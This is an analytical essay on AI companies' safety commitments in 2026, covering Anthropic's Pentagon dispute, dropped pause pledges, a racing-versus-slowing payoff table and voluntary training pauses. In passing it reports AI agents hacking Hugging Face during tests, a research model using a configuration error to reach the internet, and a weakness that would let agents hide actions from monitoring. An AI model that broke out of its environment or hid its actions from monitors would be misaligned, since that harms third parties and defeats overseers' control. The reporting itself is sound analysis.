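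The refusal did bring in some users, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. But Anthropic's revenue came mostly from businesses and was growing very fast before the dispute, so the share listing is not evidence that the refusal was profitable.

### Two readings of the refusal

Anthropic's conduct is the strongest evidence against the claim that pressure always overrides good intentions. Its leaders faced a direct threat, a three-day deadline and competitors ready to replace the company. They could probably have signed something like OpenAI's agreement and told their staff that the red lines had survived. Instead, they kept the limits that the company had written into its Pentagon policy at the start, when keeping them required no sacrifice.

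Sceptics can reply that the limits were narrow and that Anthropic was already a military supplier. The surveillance ban protected only Americans. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because Claude was not yet reliable enough, and Amodei said in his 26 February statement that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had also offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, which is incompatible with a literal reading of the 2018 pledge against such weapons.

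Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular military operation. According to Adevărul, Al Jazeera reported that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the month of the ultimatum, Anthropic also dropped a separate pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

Michael denies that Anthropic's limits were narrow. In the November interview quoted by Freedom Bunker, he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The company's offer to the Pentagon kept only two limits, according to the court record. He may have meant the commercial terms, which are stricter and which many defence contractors presumably use.

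The stand probably also helped Anthropic's reputation, which matters a great deal to a company that recruits people by promising to take safety seriously. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei may have said this out of conviction, or because he feared that his researchers would leave. Either explanation is evidence that good motives have some influence. If he feared resignations, Anthropic's researchers had the bargaining power that Google's seem to have lacked.

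Anthropic refused only two uses, so it should not be treated as an opponent of military AI, which it never claimed to be. But the narrowness of its limits is a poor reason to doubt its sincerity about those two uses. The refusal fits Amodei's earlier essays, which supported military AI for democracies but not its use against their own citizens, better than it fits pacifism or a search for publicity. Still, pressure had already led the company to give up every other restriction.

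### Why the companies are not a clean comparison

The contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI may come from a selection effect, because Anthropic's founders chose each other. They left OpenAI in 2021 because they worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, as WGCU recounts, so the people most likely to refuse the Pentagon's demand had already gathered in one company five years before it came. The contrast shows that people with strong convictions can act on them if they control a company, but it does not show whether pressure weakened anyone's convictions at OpenAI.

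The companies also started from different positions. Anthropic was defending limits that the Pentagon had accepted for more than a year, and its models were already in use on classified networks, which gave it some bargaining power. OpenAI was trying to enter those networks and had no such limits to defend there.

The companies also did not decide independently. OpenAI signed after the government had shown what it would do to a company that refused. By then the Pentagon badly needed a replacement for Claude, which may have helped OpenAI get better terms than it would have a month earlier. Google signed in April, after both companies had decided, and accepted a clause that experts consider unenforceable.

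The Pentagon may not have treated the companies equally either. Amodei's memo said Anthropic was punished partly because it hadn't supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. Amodei had an interest in saying so, but Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" when he banned it. If officials disliked Anthropic from the start, they may have rejected compromises from it that they would have accepted from OpenAI.

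Only Anthropic refused. At least six other companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, accepted broadly similar terms. Anthropic differs from them in its founders, its customers, its history with the Pentagon and its politics, and a single refusal cannot show which of these mattered. The comparison is even weaker evidence about researchers, because executives made the decision in every case. Amodei could have signed on 27 February without any change in Anthropic's researchers or their motives.

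## Promises to slow down when rivals may not

An AI company that slows its own research may fall behind every competitor that doesn't, a risk it doesn't run by refusing a military contract. Promises to slow down are therefore a harder test of whether AI companies have a real choice under competition.

### When slowing down makes sense

In this example, two firms must each choose between slowing down and racing. The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm, depending on what the other firm does. Racing alone could be worth 3 or 5, so the table has a row for each value.

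| The firm's choice | If the other firm slows down | If the other firm races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone earns 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, when racing alone earns 5 | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other firm slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4p on average. If racing alone earns 3, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better when 4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3.

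Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both firms prefer slowing down together to any other outcome, but a firm that sees only a 50% chance that its rival will slow down should race, because racing earns 2.5 on average and slowing down earns 2. If inspectors could raise that estimate to 80%, slowing down would earn 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the firm would slow down even though its motives had not changed.

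If racing alone earns 5, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from slowing down, whatever p is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down "if you do" works in an assurance game, because each firm wants to keep it once it trusts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by breaking the promise, so the firms also need a penalty. Fining a firm more than 1 for racing alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

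Better motives can help too. Suppose that racing alone earns 5, but each firm counts its rival's result half as much as its own, a crude way to model concern for other people. Slowing down together is now worth 6, racing alone 5, racing together 3 and slowing down alone 2.5. Such a firm should slow down if it thinks its rival has more than a 1/3 chance of doing the same, but should still race if its rival is certain to race. Only a firm that counted its rival's result more than two-thirds as much as its own would slow down whatever its rival did.

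People with good motives can therefore end up racing, and their beliefs about their rivals may matter more than how much they care. The example leaves out a lot, including the chance to watch a rival and respond, which makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### OpenAI's Charter

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it was worried that the last stage of developing it would become a race with no time for precautions.

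This was a promise to give up the race to a rival that was ahead and trustworthy, rather than to slow down if others did. If the leading rival believed the promise, it could take its time over safety.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the Charter's condition, so its promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it remains untested. The closest it came to a test was in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Sam Altman approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Reuters. Amodei declined. The board was also looking for a new chief executive, so the approach is poor evidence that it was applying the Charter.

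By 2026 someone could have argued that the condition for OpenAI's promise was close to being met. Dave Karpf, a critic of Anthropic who studies the public statements of technology executives, wrote that the company was "currently winning that AI race" (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). But OpenAI's leaders decide whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to AGI, so the promise requires nothing of OpenAI until they decide that they have lost. While the leading companies are only months apart, none of them has to concede that another will get there first.

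### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise was more demanding because it did not depend on what anyone else did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models by how dangerous they might be and set safeguards for each level. The company pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

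Critics thought the promise was dropped just as it was becoming likely to matter. Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, told TIME he was concerned that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic attributed the rewrite of its policy to competition. The Pentagon's ultimatum came in the same week but is unlikely to be the reason, because it concerned military uses and Anthropic must have begun rewriting such a long policy well before that week.

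Kaplan's argument matches the 0 in the example, the value of slowing down alone. It is about safety as well as money, so a person with a strong pro-social motive could accept it. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have made the same argument then. Its expectations seem to have changed. It had hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would make such rules binding. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others did publish similar policies, but these gave Anthropic little assurance that its rivals would pause, and the US government had not made pausing compulsory. In the example's terms, Anthropic's estimate of p may have fallen too low. That would explain the change without any loss of good intentions, but a simpler explanation could also fit, which is that the company had more revenue to lose than in 2023.

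### A letter with the employers' blessing

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist among the first signatories. A day later the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

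The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but none of them promised to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone.

If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as that headline suggests, knowing that a rival's staff would like to slow down does not change a company's best choice, which is still to race. That knowledge could be enough to stop the race in an assurance game, where each company does best by slowing down if its rivals do too. The signatories wanted technical tools as well as public support, which suggests they did not think goodwill would be enough.

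Signing this letter required very little sacrifice. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and Amodei signed it himself. Employees of those two companies were agreeing with their managers, whereas the Google staff who signed the letter against classified work were opposing theirs. About twice as many people signed this safer letter. The comparison is rough because its signers came from several companies, but it is a reason not to assume that all 1,200 of them acted out of conscience.

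### OpenAI's pauses

Some companies did more than sign. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took several steps without waiting for a rival to do the same:

| Step | Known cost | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model, 7 August | Delay to a model it had not yet released | Tests of Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold, announced 18 August | Research delays and more computing for monitoring | Its AI agents had hacked another company |
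| Anthropic promises to admit independent evaluators, 12 September | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | Faster AI progress and the same hack |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | Less than two weeks of training | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Revenue from a new model | Its researchers had raised safety concerns |
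| Anthropic delays training its next model, announced 30 November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities in OpenAI's safety rules.

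The August pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused "significant costs and delays", and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* calls the slowdown an unusual step for a company that had been speeding up its safety checks as competition intensified. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing Astra six days later.

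Altman's stated motive for the pause was a commitment to step in when OpenAI's models improved faster than its ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. But self-interest could explain the pause equally well. The example assumes that slowing down alone is always worse than racing together. That no longer holds if a company's own agents may soon attack somebody else, because lawsuits, angry customers and new laws could make carrying on without repairs worth less than 0. Even a purely selfish company should then stop, whatever its rivals do.

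OpenAI also faced political pressure. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) linked the slowdown to a threat of Senate action by Bernie Sanders. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop, though, so it must have had some choice. Not all of its competitors slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

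The September pause had a similar cause. A research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it rebuilt its defences. The company resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers and find the weak points.

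METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but neither organisation had verified this. A rival deciding whether to slow down would therefore have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own claim that it was now being careful.

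The halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that researchers can influence their employer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. At Google, managers had signed the Pentagon contract despite objections from hundreds of staff. The outcomes may have differed because a model that acts without authorisation is also a bad product, so OpenAI's researchers were asking for something its customers would want too. Staff who object to a military contract are asking their company to turn away a customer.

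### Amodei's call to slow down, and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He argued this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

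Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

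Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. If he is right, companies would stop competing over products but keep racing inside their laboratories, where the Hugging Face attack began.

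Governments were less welcoming. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Within weeks, however, Trump agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and several leading American companies signed a voluntary accord with him on policing themselves. Neither measure limits the pace of AI development, though the hotline might make each government slightly less suspicious of the other.

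Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in persuading everyone to slow down at once. Amodei himself wrote that the coordinated slowdown he called for would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The essay also cannot show whether the companies would slow down if their rivals did. A firm that would do so has good reason to call for a joint slowdown, but so does a firm that hopes to race ahead while its rival slows down. Willingness to accept independent evaluators would help to distinguish them, because a company that planned to cheat would not want outsiders checking its work.

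In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says AI companies have only partly kept their promise to let evaluators in. He thinks it is good that they admit evaluators, but says they don't give them the full access employees have, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. If he is right, competition is weakening an arrangement that was supposed to make it safer for companies to stop competing.

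### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January. He also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic wanted the extra time to protect its model from theft and make the model behave more reliably. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that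 advanced the state of the art before using it to help improve the next one.

This delay is the hardest of the 2026 steps to explain by an incident. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no security breach, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. Outsiders have only his word for that. In July Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, so Anthropic had some of the same reasons for caution as OpenAI.

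Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up almost half of it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that small-scale research continued during the delay, so the real loss is probably smaller. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so six weeks would use up only about 12% to 23% of that gap. Fear of China is therefore a weak argument against a six-week pause, but a stronger one against an indefinite pause that China did not join.

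Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The rise doesn't prove that the delay did the company no financial harm, because Amodei had also written in the same essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software from outside suppliers. Shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell that day. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's description of "costly delays" in launching models, and also reports that Anthropic had kept releasing new ones in the preceding months.

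Caution may also help a company recruit, which would offset some of the disadvantage of slowing down. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. If careful companies attract scarce researchers, the payoff from slowing down alone might rise from 0 to 1. In the assurance game, a firm should then slow down if the chance that its rival will do so is above 1/2, not 2/3. Researchers' motives could thus influence several companies at once through their choice of employer. However, thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly because they think it will help them get the job.

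Anthropic may also have wanted to influence new laws. Amodei proposed legislation that would make every leading company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successor. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days. A company that cared about safety but doubted its rivals would wait briefly on its own and offer to wait longer if the law bound everyone. A company that expected stricter rules and wanted to help write them would do the same. Control of Congress was about to change hands, and calls for restrictions were growing.

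Many people who share Amodei's worries think he is doing far too little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, was one of the speakers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar answered the November essay by promoting a bill he had drafted with Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

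Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. Only the first depends on what rivals do. In his reply, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Credible promises from rivals could persuade Amodei to stop only if he would; otherwise, he thinks stopping is a mistake even when everyone does it.

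By most accounts, Anthropic was at or near the front in November, so its delay does not show what it would do if it were behind. Even its weaker policy of February 2026 allowed it to pause when it had a significant lead. The company has said it will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January. An extension would be much stronger evidence of its motives if a competitor had overtaken it by then.
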